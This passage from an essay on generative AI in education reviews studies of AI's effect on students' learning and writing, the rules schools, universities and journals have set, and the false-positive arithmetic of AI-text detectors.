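Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise serious doubts about this in a published comment. They calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the paper did not make clear how it corrected for false positives from so many tests. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People who used the search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that handing over more work creates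 more debt. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may have affected the results. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings against reading too much into a small study.

Even a larger version of the study would not have shown how using AI affects writing skill because, as Lira and colleagues note, it did not test how well people write without AI. Naturally, people can't quote sentences they didn't write, and someone who has forgotten the wording of an essay may still be able to write another.

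*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested knowledge more directly with 55 programming students. Those who used AI scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the others. On a later quiz about the work, taken without AI, the AI users scored 41% and the others 53%. Twelve of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. The gap on the quiz was about the same after 48 hours, so the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. This may be because they spent less time on the work. On one task they took about six minutes, while the others took more than eleven.

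### Who writes first

*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary essay assignment. The researchers randomly assigned 900 adults in China to one of three ways of writing a short argumentative essay on either a ban on private cars in city centers or a four-day work week.

One group had to state a position and outline three to five points before the AI panel would open. They then compared their points with the model's, recorded at least one disagreement, and rewrote the final text in their own words. A second group was told to let the AI generate the essay and use it with minimal changes. The third group wrote without AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI, and two raters scored the essays without knowing which group each writer had been in.

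The people who had adopted the AI's text reasoned worse in the second essay than those who had never used AI, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale (an effect size of −0.28). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had adopted the AI's text outscored only about 39% of those who had never used AI. The people who had outlined first did not score below the group without AI.

The group without AI had just written a whole argumentative essay, so they came to the second one with fresh practice that the adopters had missed. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost the ability to argue, and twenty minutes is too short for that to happen. Missing that practice is closer to Hauk's worry about children never developing a skill than to an adult losing one, and it could matter a good deal if it happened with every assignment.

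The outlining group also did more of everything, including revising and comparing, and spent about a minute longer on the first essay, so the experiment can't show that the outline itself protected them. The adopters were following an instruction that a sensible teacher wouldn't give, though many students might behave that way unprompted when a deadline is close. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Their main analysis left out 241 of the 900 people, but the result held when they estimated the missing scores and included everyone.

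### A week later at Middlebury

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let students use AI however they liked and got more favorable results. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. About half the students could use AI. All the students then took a short test without it. A week later, without warning, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI.

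Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 higher. The results from the second session narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to break its rules. Leaving out those who admitted cheating cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

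The essay results are less settled than the test results. The July 2026 version of the paper reported that essay quality changed little while students could use AI, but the October version reports a gain of 0.34.

Judging by the chat logs, the benefit may have depended on how students used AI. Among those who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and most of the rest did both. Graders rated the essays of those who had it do the work 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were slightly below the others'. By the paper's percentages, this group was only about six students. They chose to use AI this way, and may have cared less about the topic from the start.

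This may also not have been a test of writing, because both essays were on the same topic. A student who understood CRISPR better in the first week could write a better essay about it in the second without having become a better writer. The largest improvement was in the use of evidence, which fits that explanation, though graders also rated the prose clearer.

Students with AI spent a smaller share of their 35 minutes writing and a larger share reading and searching. That could be worthwhile in a biology course, but in a writing course it means less of the practice the course is supposed to provide.

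### Homework over months and years

In the Middlebury experiment, AI saved students almost no time because they had nothing else to do if they finished early. At home, they can finish early and do something else.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) studied students using ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on an interactive graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning from the word problems fell by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. The paper also links the change to weaker knowledge.

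The longest study of the effect on exams, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 students in China in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months, across nine subjects. The study compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change in other students' results over the same months. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell by 30%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

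The losses were concentrated among roughly 80% of the AI users, who finished their homework exceptionally fast and scored high on it. Strömberg and colleagues think these students were having AI do their homework. Users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little.

These students chose when to start using AI, so some of the decline may have other causes. A teenager who has lost interest in school might both start using a chatbot and do worse in exams. The size of the effect also calls for some caution, because it is far larger than any loss the randomized experiments found. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* gives the drop in monthly exams as 1.4 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would take an average student down to about the 8th percentile. Even a quarter of that loss would be larger than the effect Liu and colleagues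 found after one essay.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how each group did without AI, compared with people who had practiced without it.

| What people did with AI | When they worked without it | Difference from the group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with a plain chatbot | After practice | 17% lower grades |
| Mathematics problems with hints | After practice | About none |
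| Cover letters with an AI rewrite | Same session | 0.38 SD better |
| Cover letters with an AI rewrite | One day later | 0.41 SD better |
| Argumentative essay, adopting the AI's text | 15 to 20 minutes later | 0.28 SD worse |
| Argumentative essay, outlining first | 15 to 20 minutes later | No loss detected |
| Essay on a technical topic, free use of AI | One week later | 0.24 SD better |

Whether the AI gives answers or help explains part of this. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners toward different uses of the same tool. In four, learners steered toward hints, explanations or their own notes scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, test scores did not clearly differ. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes an Anthropic experiment in which people who learned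 new programming skills with AI scored 17% worse on a later test. Those who used the AI to understand the task avoided this loss.

*iRULER* (2026) compared three kinds of AI feedback on people's writing and found that how much skill carried over depended on which kind they received. The most useful kind let writers see and adjust the assessment criteria.

The cover letters are the main exception, since people learned even though the AI gave them a finished rewrite. They had just had a lesson on the principles the rewrite followed, so they knew what to look for. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay usually hasn't been taught what makes that essay good.

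The evidence that people should try first, before using AI, is promising but more limited, and it comes mostly from Liu and colleagues' experiment, which combined the outline with other work. Kosmyna and colleagues also found that people who had first written alone remembered more when they later used AI, but that finding comes from the doubtful fourth session. Still, asking for an outline first takes a teacher little effort, and it is the only arrangement in these experiments that let people use AI on an argumentative essay without a measurable loss in the next one.

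Waiting a day or a week before the test made little difference. The gaps in the cover letter and programming experiments barely changed, and the one at Middlebury shrank somewhat. The Chinese students' losses grew with time, but those students kept using AI throughout. Testing people a week after one session shows whether they forget what they learned in it, but not what happens when they miss the practice that a hundred assignments would have given them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about recent short experiments, which "do not by themselves establish durable skill loss".

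Researchers disagree most about who is at risk. Lira and colleagues found that weak and strong writers benefited equally. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* registered a trial of an AI drafting assistant for lawyers at different levels of expertise. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary of the results, senior lawyers did better afterward when working without the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. That supports a skill-first rule. So does the concern of Meyer, a researcher quoted in West Side Spirit's *Can AI Really Help You Become a Better Writer?*, that these tools could harm very weak writers and young children. But in the Chinese data, high achievers lost more than other students, so existing skill is evidently not enough to protect students who stop practicing.

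### Why large average gains do not settle it

People who favor accepting AI can cite many meta-analyses that report large gains from AI in education. But the studies in these meta-analyses often measure how students perform while using AI, so a higher score may show only that the model writes well.

*Optimizing academic engagement and mental health through AI* shows how large such figures can get. It compared the writing of students who used a language model with guidance, without guidance, or not at all. The guided group and the group without a model differed by 5.16 standard deviations. On the imaginary 40-question arithmetic test, that would be 41 extra correct answers, which is more than the test allows. *From tool to scaffold*, a study of 53 Saudi students learning English, reports a gain of 2.09 in writing proficiency from structured work with AI. By comparison, one-to-one human tutoring,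 one of the most effective things schools do, has a pooled effect of about 0.29.

A few results like these can change an average a great deal. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested learners without AI and found an average gain of 0.19. If a meta-analysis weighted studies equally, adding the Saudi result to those 14 would raise the average to 0.32. Adding the 5.16 as well would raise it to 0.62, and a reader who saw only that number would not know that most of the studies found modest effects.

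The 0.19 is the more useful figure. It suggests that learners who had used AI usually did a little better than those who hadn't, once they had to work without it. It is close to the 0.14 that Hembree and Dessart found for calculators. But the experiments were in mathematics, coding, language learning, economics, medicine, and science and engineering, and none of those categories is essay writing. Some of the tools were also tutors with built-in restrictions that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

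*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference by length of study or type of measurement, but that finding doesn't help much either. Sorting studies by the type of test does not necessarily separate students who had AI during the test from those who didn't. And if few of the studies lasted long, a comparison by length could easily miss a loss that takes two years to appear.

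In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on how well people did with AI overestimated how well those who had asked for help would do without it. Teachers may be making the same mistake with grades. The Decoder reports that a Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades found that the share of top grades in courses heavy on writing or programming had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT's release, with the effect concentrated in unsupervised homework.

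### The experiment that would decide it

A better test would last at least a year and take place in ordinary writing courses. Researchers would randomly assign whole classes to one of three rules: no AI, free use of AI, or AI only after students have written their own draft. At the start and end, students would write supervised essays without AI, on subjects they had not studied with it, and graders would not know which class an essay came from. Students would also write one essay with AI at the end, because a class that had used it all year might be much better at working with it.

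Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but some studies have done parts of it. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* followed 92 Chinese students for nine weeks and included a delayed writing test, but both groups used AI. *From product scoring to online language processing* randomly assigned 297 students to one of two kinds of AI feedback or to a control group, then gave them a separate writing task. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* randomly assigned 312 students in a first-year writing course to feedback from AI, feedback from a teacher, or almost none. AI feedback helped their writing as much as the teacher's did, but a good revision made with feedback doesn't show how well a student would write the next essay alone.

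Researchers can test writing instruction over a full school year. *Replication of Strategic and Interactive Writing Instruction* describes a year-long trial, without AI, that covered 294 deaf students and 50 teachers in 20 American schools. Each teacher used either the new method or the usual one, and researchers measured students' writing at the start and end of the year. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British classrooms, recommends a similar approach for AI, with each student kept on one kind of support for several months and assessed using outside tests.

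The trial would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and more if researchers assigned whole classes. Keeping the comparison group from using AI would be even harder. Liu and colleagues had to exclude 69 of the 328 people in their group without AI because they showed signs of having used it, even though the task was a single short essay. Over a year of homework, enough students might break the rule that both groups would work in much the same way. A finding of no difference could then mean either that AI was harmless or that both groups had used it.

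Even so, the results could change what schools do. If students who used AI freely wrote as well on their own as those who had gone without it, the main argument for a skill-first rule would fail. If they fell behind but the students who drafted first did not, teachers could allow AI from the start and control when students use it during an assignment. The CAN schools similarly taught mental arithmetic alongside calculators.

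## Rules for student writing, and whether they can be enforced

Liu and colleagues told one group to write a single short essay without AI, but could not keep AI out of the group. A school that forbids AI in homework has the same problem with every assignment. The calculator's history helps little here, because a proctor can see a calculator and keep it out of an exam room. Teachers have also made rules about spell checkers, Wikipedia and grammar software, which students used for the same kind of work they now do with chatbots.

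### Spell checkers, Wikipedia and grammar software

Word processors began to check spelling in the 1980s, and examiners who let candidates type had to decide whether to allow it. Their decisions differed. ETS gives candidates for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, a simple word processor with no spelling or grammar checker, so that candidates who type have no advantage over those who write by hand. British exam boards let some candidates type if that is how they normally work, but generally require the school to switch the checker off. The American national writing assessment of 2011 supplied a spell checker because its designers wanted to know how well students write with the usual computer tools.

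Hardly any teachers tried to stop students from checking their spelling at home. Spelling usually counts for little in an essay's grade, and a teacher can test a child's spelling by dictating twenty words in class.

Wikipedia worried teachers because it could be wrong. In early 2007 the history department at Middlebury College, in Vermont, voted to bar students from citing it. Neil Waters, who taught Japanese history there, had noticed several students wrongly claim in an exam that Jesuits had supported the Shimabara Rebellion, a 17th-century uprising, and he traced the error to Wikipedia. Students could still read Wikipedia and use it to find sources, although newspapers called the rule a ban, but they couldn't blame it for their errors. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, agreed that students shouldn't cite encyclopedias.

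Many teachers still forbid students to cite Wikipedia, though some also assign students to improve its articles. The rule has lasted partly because teachers can easily enforce it by checking footnotes, whereas they could not have enforced a rule against reading Wikipedia.

Grammar software is harder to write rules for because its makers keep adding features. Grammarly began by marking errors, later offered to rephrase whole sentences, and in 2023 added a language model that writes new text on request. A university that had recommended it for correcting punctuation was now recommending a program that could draft an essay. In the 2023–24 academic year, the University of North Georgia put a student on probation after an AI-text detector flagged her paper. She said she had only used Grammarly to correct it.

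Some universities now base their rules on what a program does instead of naming the program. The University of Sydney's *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly* says students must acknowledge any tool that uses generative AI to paraphrase or translate, but need not acknowledge one that only corrects basic spelling and grammar.

### Bans and what replaced them

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Students could still open it on a phone or at home, and individual schools could ask for access. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the restriction. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the schools to overlook what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it at work.

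New York City public schools' ban on ChatGPT lasted about four months, while most exam boards took years to allow calculators. When the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban in May 2023, he could not have known how chatbots affected students' writing. His reversal therefore supports the prediction that schools will accept AI, but it is little evidence on whether they should.

Universities set rules nearly as quickly. In January 2023, Sciences Po in Paris banned students from using ChatGPT for their work without disclosing it, unless a teacher had assigned its use. The University of Hong Kong banned ChatGPT from coursework in February and allowed it from the next academic year. In July, the 24 British research universities of the Russell Group agreed on principles that committed them to teaching students to use AI properly.

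Many universities then left the details to each course. In its University of Melbourne's *Guidelines for allowing student GenAI use in assessment*, the university requires students to acknowledge any use of AI and lets the coordinator of each subject decide how much to allow. Coordinators can add a ready-made statement to an assignment, choosing from several levels of use. The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins and colleagues proposed in 2023, originally had five levels:

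1. No AI.
2. AI for generating ideas and planning the structure.
3. AI for editing the student's own text.
4. AI for parts of the task, with the student evaluating the results.
5. Full use of AI.

A scale like this fits the range of AI writing assistance much better than a ban does. A history lecturer who wants students to plan their own arguments could allow AI only for editing, although students might not follow that rule.

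Some authorities have recently become stricter. In New South Wales, Australia, schools assess half of a student's result for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification. From the class of 2027, they may set only one take-home task, worth at most 15% of that half, or 7.5% of the total (NSW Department of Education, *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments*, 2026). According to Information Age's *NSW restricts take-home assessments over AI fears* (2026), the education minister, Prue Car, had first asked for a complete moratorium on unsupervised take-home tasks. The article also mentions bans on AI for many school years in Norway and China.

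The limit in New South Wales resembles the calculator-free section of a mathematics test because it makes room for unaided work without banning the tool everywhere. It exempts courses where students produce a major work, such as English Extension 2, presumably because nobody can complete one in a supervised room. Some of the longest writing students do at school is therefore still unsupervised.

### What teachers and students report

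Only 33% of American teachers in a 2026 poll said that their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 52% had received no guidance or weren't sure what the guidance was. Ipsos polled 545 teachers, from preschool to twelfth grade, for the broadcaster NPR in April and May, and published the results in *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026). Of those polled, 78% agreed that schools should teach responsible use of AI, but 54% said that the statement that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking described their views very or extremely well.

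Someone can hold both opinions, much as most parents and teachers in 1979 wanted pupils to use calculators after learning written methods. The phrase "responsible use" is vague enough to include a rule that students learn the skill first.

In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 39% of teachers said they required more work by hand because of AI, and the same share said they required more work in class. Sixteen percent assigned less homework, and only 13% had redesigned assignments so that students could or should use AI. Nearly half of the teachers surveyed taught first to fifth grade, where children write few long essays at home, so the change in high schools may be larger.

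The poll also asked teachers to compare AI with past technological changes such as computers or the internet, and 74% said that AI had bigger implications for schools, while 10% said that it was no different. The question did not mention calculators, and the teachers may be wrong, but most of them don't accept the comparison with earlier technology that people often make.

Students use AI far more than their teachers invite them to in assignments. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 88% of the 1,041 undergraduates it surveyed had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% had put AI-generated text directly into that work. In Australia, a 2025 national index found that 78.9% of secondary and university students use generative AI, according to IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese report that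 draws on The Guardian.

Of the British students surveyed, 88% said they had used AI for assessed work, but only 18% said they had pasted in its text. A policy that treats every use as cheating would make nearly all of them offenders, including students who only asked for an explanation.

### What people count as acceptable

Where written policies are missing or unread, students work out their own norms. For *The New Calculator?*, Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 undergraduates and 11 educators at two British universities between December 2023 and February 2024. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes and covered how people used AI, what they thought was allowed and whether they talked about it. Two of the researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

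Both universities had published guidance before the interviews began, but it had reached few people. Nine of the 11 educators did not know about the official guidelines. Nine students knew that guidelines existed but hadn't read them, and four had never heard of them. Seventeen found their university's message unclear.

The students had nevertheless come up with similar rules. Fourteen said that AI could help with the work but shouldn't do it for them. Thirteen said that students should add something of their own and not copy AI's text word for word, and four said that using it without a reference would be dishonest. Seven of the educators also accepted AI as an aid to learning if students still did the core work, though six opposed using it for assignments.

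These norms leave a lot open. Fifteen of the 26 students used AI to structure their work, for example by getting an outline with headings and key points. By Kirschner's distinction, a student who takes an outline from a chatbot may have handed over more thinking than one who takes a sentence. Yet the students objected most clearly to copying sentences, probably because plagiarism rules had dominated their universities' guidance on AI. Those rules protect the authorship of words and ideas, and were not designed to ensure that students practice planning an argument.

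Vague rules also made people afraid to talk about AI. Seven students worried about accusations of plagiarism, and seven educators admitted they didn't discuss AI openly because of what colleagues might think. One tutor described a professor who gave all essays written with AI a zero and another who had no problem with them.

Simkute and colleagues interviewed a small group of volunteers, mostly from the humanities, and most of the educators among them were doctoral students or junior staff. Three of the five researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. The interviews help show how norms form, but not how common each norm is. Despite the paper's title, only four students compared AI with earlier inventions such as calculators or the internet.

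People who teach technical subjects make the comparison with calculators more often. For *Prompting the Professoriate* (2025), Lopez-Miranda, Timbers and Alexander interviewed 42 data science instructors in ten countries, many of whom saw language models as inevitable classroom tools, like calculators or Wikipedia. About 58% had already used them in teaching, at least for demonstrations, while 31% had not and did not plan to. If instructors in one field are this divided, a student taking four courses can expect several different rules.

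### The exam room and the kitchen table

Teachers never kept calculators out of homework either. A teacher who assigned long division could not tell which students had used a calculator. This did limited damage, because a proctor could watch the same students do long division in an exam.

When teachers assign essays, the homework is often the main thing they grade, and a ten-page research paper takes too long to write in a supervised room. A school can therefore ban AI from short pieces written under supervision about as easily as it can ban calculators from a test, but it has no similar way to enforce a ban for long papers.

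A rule that allows some uses of AI is even harder to enforce. A proctor only has to check whether a calculator is on the desk. A teacher enforcing a rule that permits editing but not drafting would have to know what the student asked the chatbot to do, which a finished paragraph seldom shows.

The take-home essay was never completely secure. Before chatbots, students could buy essays, and others had help from a parent or an older sibling. But essay mills were expensive, and the buyer had to find a stranger and wait, which discouraged many students who might otherwise have been tempted. Chatbots removed that deterrent, which schools had relied on without having to think about it.

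### How many honest students a detector would flag

An AI-text detector, which estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it, seems to offer a way to make rules for student writing enforceable again. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags.

A rate of 1% sounds reassuring. Suppose that 10,000 students each submit an essay and that 500 of them had AI write it. The detector catches 80% of those, which is 400 essays. It also flags 1% of the 9,500 honest essays, which is 95. The share of flagged students who are honest is

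95 / (400 + 95) = 19%

Nearly one in five of the accused students did nothing wrong. A lecturer who knows only that the detector has a 1% error rate might assume that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty.

The result depends heavily on how many students had AI write the essay, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Essays written by AI, out of 10,000 | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
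|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |

Most accusations will be correct if cheating is common but false if it is rare, and the lecturer seldom knows how many students have cheated. In all three cases, the detector flags between 80 and 99 honest students.

The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. An honest student who submitted 40 essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors fell at random. They probably don't, because a student whose plain, regular prose resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly while most others never are. A second flag against the same student is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

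### How accurate detectors are

Early AI-writing detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English proficiency test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. This put second-language writers, who may have the most to gain from AI, at greater risk of false accusation.

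The best detectors have since improved considerably. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on almost 2,000 passages by people, along with AI-written counterparts. The best commercial detector almost never misclassified either human or AI writing, while the open-source one did far worse. This is good evidence that reliable detection is possible on some texts. But the passages were texts such as reviews, news articles and résumés. A student essay that a chatbot has partly edited is harder to classify, and developers have released many new models since the study.

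Even a low error rate can be too high for a large university. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University turned off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and calculated that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Curtin University, in Western Australia, turned off Turnitin's detector at the start of 2026. It tells its teachers that they can neither reliably detect nor prohibit AI in unsupervised work.

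American schoolteachers are more hopeful. In the Ipsos poll, 36% considered detectors at least somewhat reliable, 21% did not, and 42% had never used one. Among those who had used one, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether work was the student's own, and about a quarter did so when grading. Of all the teachers polled, 64% wanted their school or district to provide detectors free.

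Even a perfect detector of AI-generated wording would not reliably show whether a student had broken a rule. If a lecturer allows AI only for editing, one student may follow the rule and hand in sentences that a model has thoroughly reworded. Another may break it by taking the whole argument of an essay on the Corn Laws from a chatbot and writing it up in their own words. The detector would be more likely to flag the first student.

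Teachers can look for other evidence. Under guidance from the NSW Department of Education, students whose work is in doubt can show their plans and drafts and answer questions about the task. These questions also test whether the student understands the essay, which is closer to what the teacher wanted to know, but they take far more time than running detection software.

### Sydney's open and secure assessments

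The University of Sydney has based its policy on the assumption that it cannot keep AI out of unsupervised work. Its staff began developing the "two-lane approach" in 2023, and in November 2024 the university announced how it would take effect (University of Sydney, 2024). From the first semester of 2025, students could use AI in assessments other than exams and tests unless their teachers forbade it. From the second semester, the university sorted assessments into two categories, and teachers could no longer forbid AI in one of them.

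When designing an assignment, a course coordinator at the University of Sydney first picks a category in the university's curriculum system and then a type of task within it, according to *The Sydney Assessment Framework*. Secure assessments are supervised in person and include exams, tests and live discussions. Open assessments are unsupervised and include essays, reports and dissertations. The coordinator may allow, restrict or prohibit AI in a secure assessment, but cannot restrict or prohibit it in an open one.

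Students then see the rule in a "Use of AI" column in the course outline. According to the University of Sydney, the system fills in this column to match the category, so a teacher can't add a ban of their own.

Suppose the history student writes his Corn Laws essay at Sydney. The essay is an open assessment, so he may use a chatbot for any part of it. He must check the facts and references, since he is responsible for any that are false. He submits the essay with a statement that gives the tool's name, version, publisher and web address and briefly describes how he used it. His coordinator may also ask for a log of his prompts and the chatbot's replies.

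If a student leaves out the statement acknowledging AI use and the marker suspects that he used it, the university may run Turnitin's detector, but it does not rely on the score alone. If he acknowledges his use, he has committed no breach, even if a chatbot wrote most of the essay.

At some point, students have to show what they can do under supervision. The University of Sydney's two-lane framework suggests pairing an open task with a secure one, so a student might hand in an essay and then answer questions about it in person. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives a humanities example of a final-year course in which students complete a series of short supervised tasks and an oral assessment alongside a longer piece of writing.

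The university refuses to use a graded scale in open assessments because it argues that any restriction it can't enforce damages the assessment's validity, meaning how well the result measures what it should. If a lecturer allows AI only for editing, some students will obey and others will have it draft the essay. The grades will then partly reflect who followed the rule, and the honest students may get lower ones. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, an essay by supporters of the approach, also distinguishes between telling students what they may do and changing the structure of the assessment so that the rule can be enforced.

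This is a strong argument against rules that depend on students' good faith, but Sydney has kept one such rule, which requires students to acknowledge their use of AI. The university can hardly enforce it any better than a ban, because it is just as hard to find out who used AI. The rule may still do some good, since students lose nothing by being honest when the use is allowed.

A more serious difficulty is that lecturers cannot require practice without AI in the open lane. The University of Sydney's August 2026 policy paper, *Education in the age of AI*, accepts that students need some independent practice, especially early in a degree, before they can judge what AI gives them. This is close to a skill-first rule, but a lecturer who wants students to write a first draft alone can require it only under supervision and otherwise has to persuade them.

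The university answers that students who skip the learning in open assessments will fail the secure ones. It plans to hold the secure assessments at "progression points", such as the end of a year, and at graduation. A student who has had a chatbot write every essay for a year would find out only then that he can't write one. In the Chinese schools that Strömberg and colleagues studied, the full loss took about two years to appear, so an early checkpoint might miss much of it.

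### The cost of supervision

The number of assessments at Sydney helps explain why it doesn't supervise them all. In 2024 it received over 2.2 million assessment submissions. It also held about 1,900 exams, with 220,000 individual sittings, and 460 tests during the semester, with 67,000 sittings. Those supervised sittings equal about 13% of the number of submissions. The university describes secure assessment as difficult, costly and intrusive, and recommends planning it across a whole degree so that not every course has to provide its own.

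Other Australian universities have had the same problem. The University of Queensland introduced secure assessments in 2026, and students complained when some courses scheduled oral exams at night and on weekends, IT之家 reports. At the Australian National University, which was consulting its staff on similar changes, one teacher called the response hysterical and feared it would set back students with disabilities and those caring for relatives.

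*AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* (Morgan, 2026) argues that for many disabled students, the tools that universities now treat as a threat are part of how they learn. Exam boards faced a smaller version of this problem with spell checkers. They could make exceptions for individual candidates because they knew what the checker did and what the exam was meant to measure. A chatbot that helps a student with dyslexia organize her notes could also write her answer, so an exception for her would need to specify which of its functions she may use.

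After a regulator criticized existing assessments as unfit for purpose, a university provost said in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that supervised, in-person exams are a poor test of students' skills. An hour of handwriting tests whether a student can compose without help, but it reveals little about whether she can find good sources or improve a draft over several weeks.

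Exam rooms are also becoming harder to control. Examiners now have to look out for glasses with built-in AI, as teachers once did for calculator watches. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who calls a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and doubts that banning the devices will solve the problem. Sydney's rules for secure assessments already require supervisors to be able to restrict smart glasses, rings and earpieces.

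Students can still use some tools when they write under supervision. Sydney lets a coordinator permit one specific AI tool for a specific purpose in some in-person tasks.

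## Rules for scholarly papers: authorship, disclosure and use

Researchers write their papers unsupervised, and journals have never wanted to change that. Unlike a university, which needs to know what a student can do alone, a journal needs to know whether a paper is right and worth publishing. Readers seldom care whether the author could have written it without help, and scientists have long let colleagues, translators and paid editors rework their sentences. Some authors are doctoral students who are still learning to write, but their supervisors can do much more about that than an editor can.

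Readers also depend on a paper's prose to check what the authors did and to build on it. They expect the papers it cites to exist, and they take the names at the top to show who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes.

### From prohibition to permission

Researchers who build language models were among the first to ban model-generated text from papers. For its 2023 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) barred such text unless the authors presented it as part of an experiment. When researchers objected, the organizers explained that authors could still use a model to polish sentences they had written themselves.

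The Science journals imposed a stricter ban that January. In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, their editor-in-chief, Thorp (2023), ruled out any text from ChatGPT or similar tools and said the journals would treat a breach as scientific misconduct. He accepted that machines play an important role in science, but only as tools, and wrote that the finished work must be expressed by "the wonderful computer in our heads". Purdy compared publishers' rules in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found that only the Science journals had forbidden AI-generated text. The Science journals required original work and did not consider a chatbot's text original.

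*Nature* chose a different rule the same month. According to NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023), it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. Researchers could use a model if they documented its use, normally in the methods section. The editorial *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science* based this on the old expectation that scientists are open about their methods, whatever technology is popular.

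Publishers mostly adopted *Nature*'s approach, which focused on who would answer for the words, rather than Thorp's, which focused on where they came from. According to EdCentral, the Science journals gave up what they called their "very restrictive stance" on 16 November 2023. Authors could now use AI in their research or writing if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments, and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. AI-generated images still needed the editors' explicit permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. The ban on text had lasted just under ten months, compared with four months for the ban in New York City's schools.

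Medical journals largely follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which ruled out AI authors in 2023. ICMJE (2024) added guidance on how to acknowledge AI assistance, and ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section, with parts for authors, reviewers and editors. JournalMetrics, a site that advises authors, says the new section requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper, and not only in the cover letter.

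The machine-learning conferences also came to allow language models, but they disagree about disclosure. ICML later dropped its ban and let authors use language models if they took full responsibility for the result. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose any use of a language model and said it could reject their papers if they hid extensive use. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they need not mention a model they had used only for writing, editing or formatting.

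### Where the rules still differ

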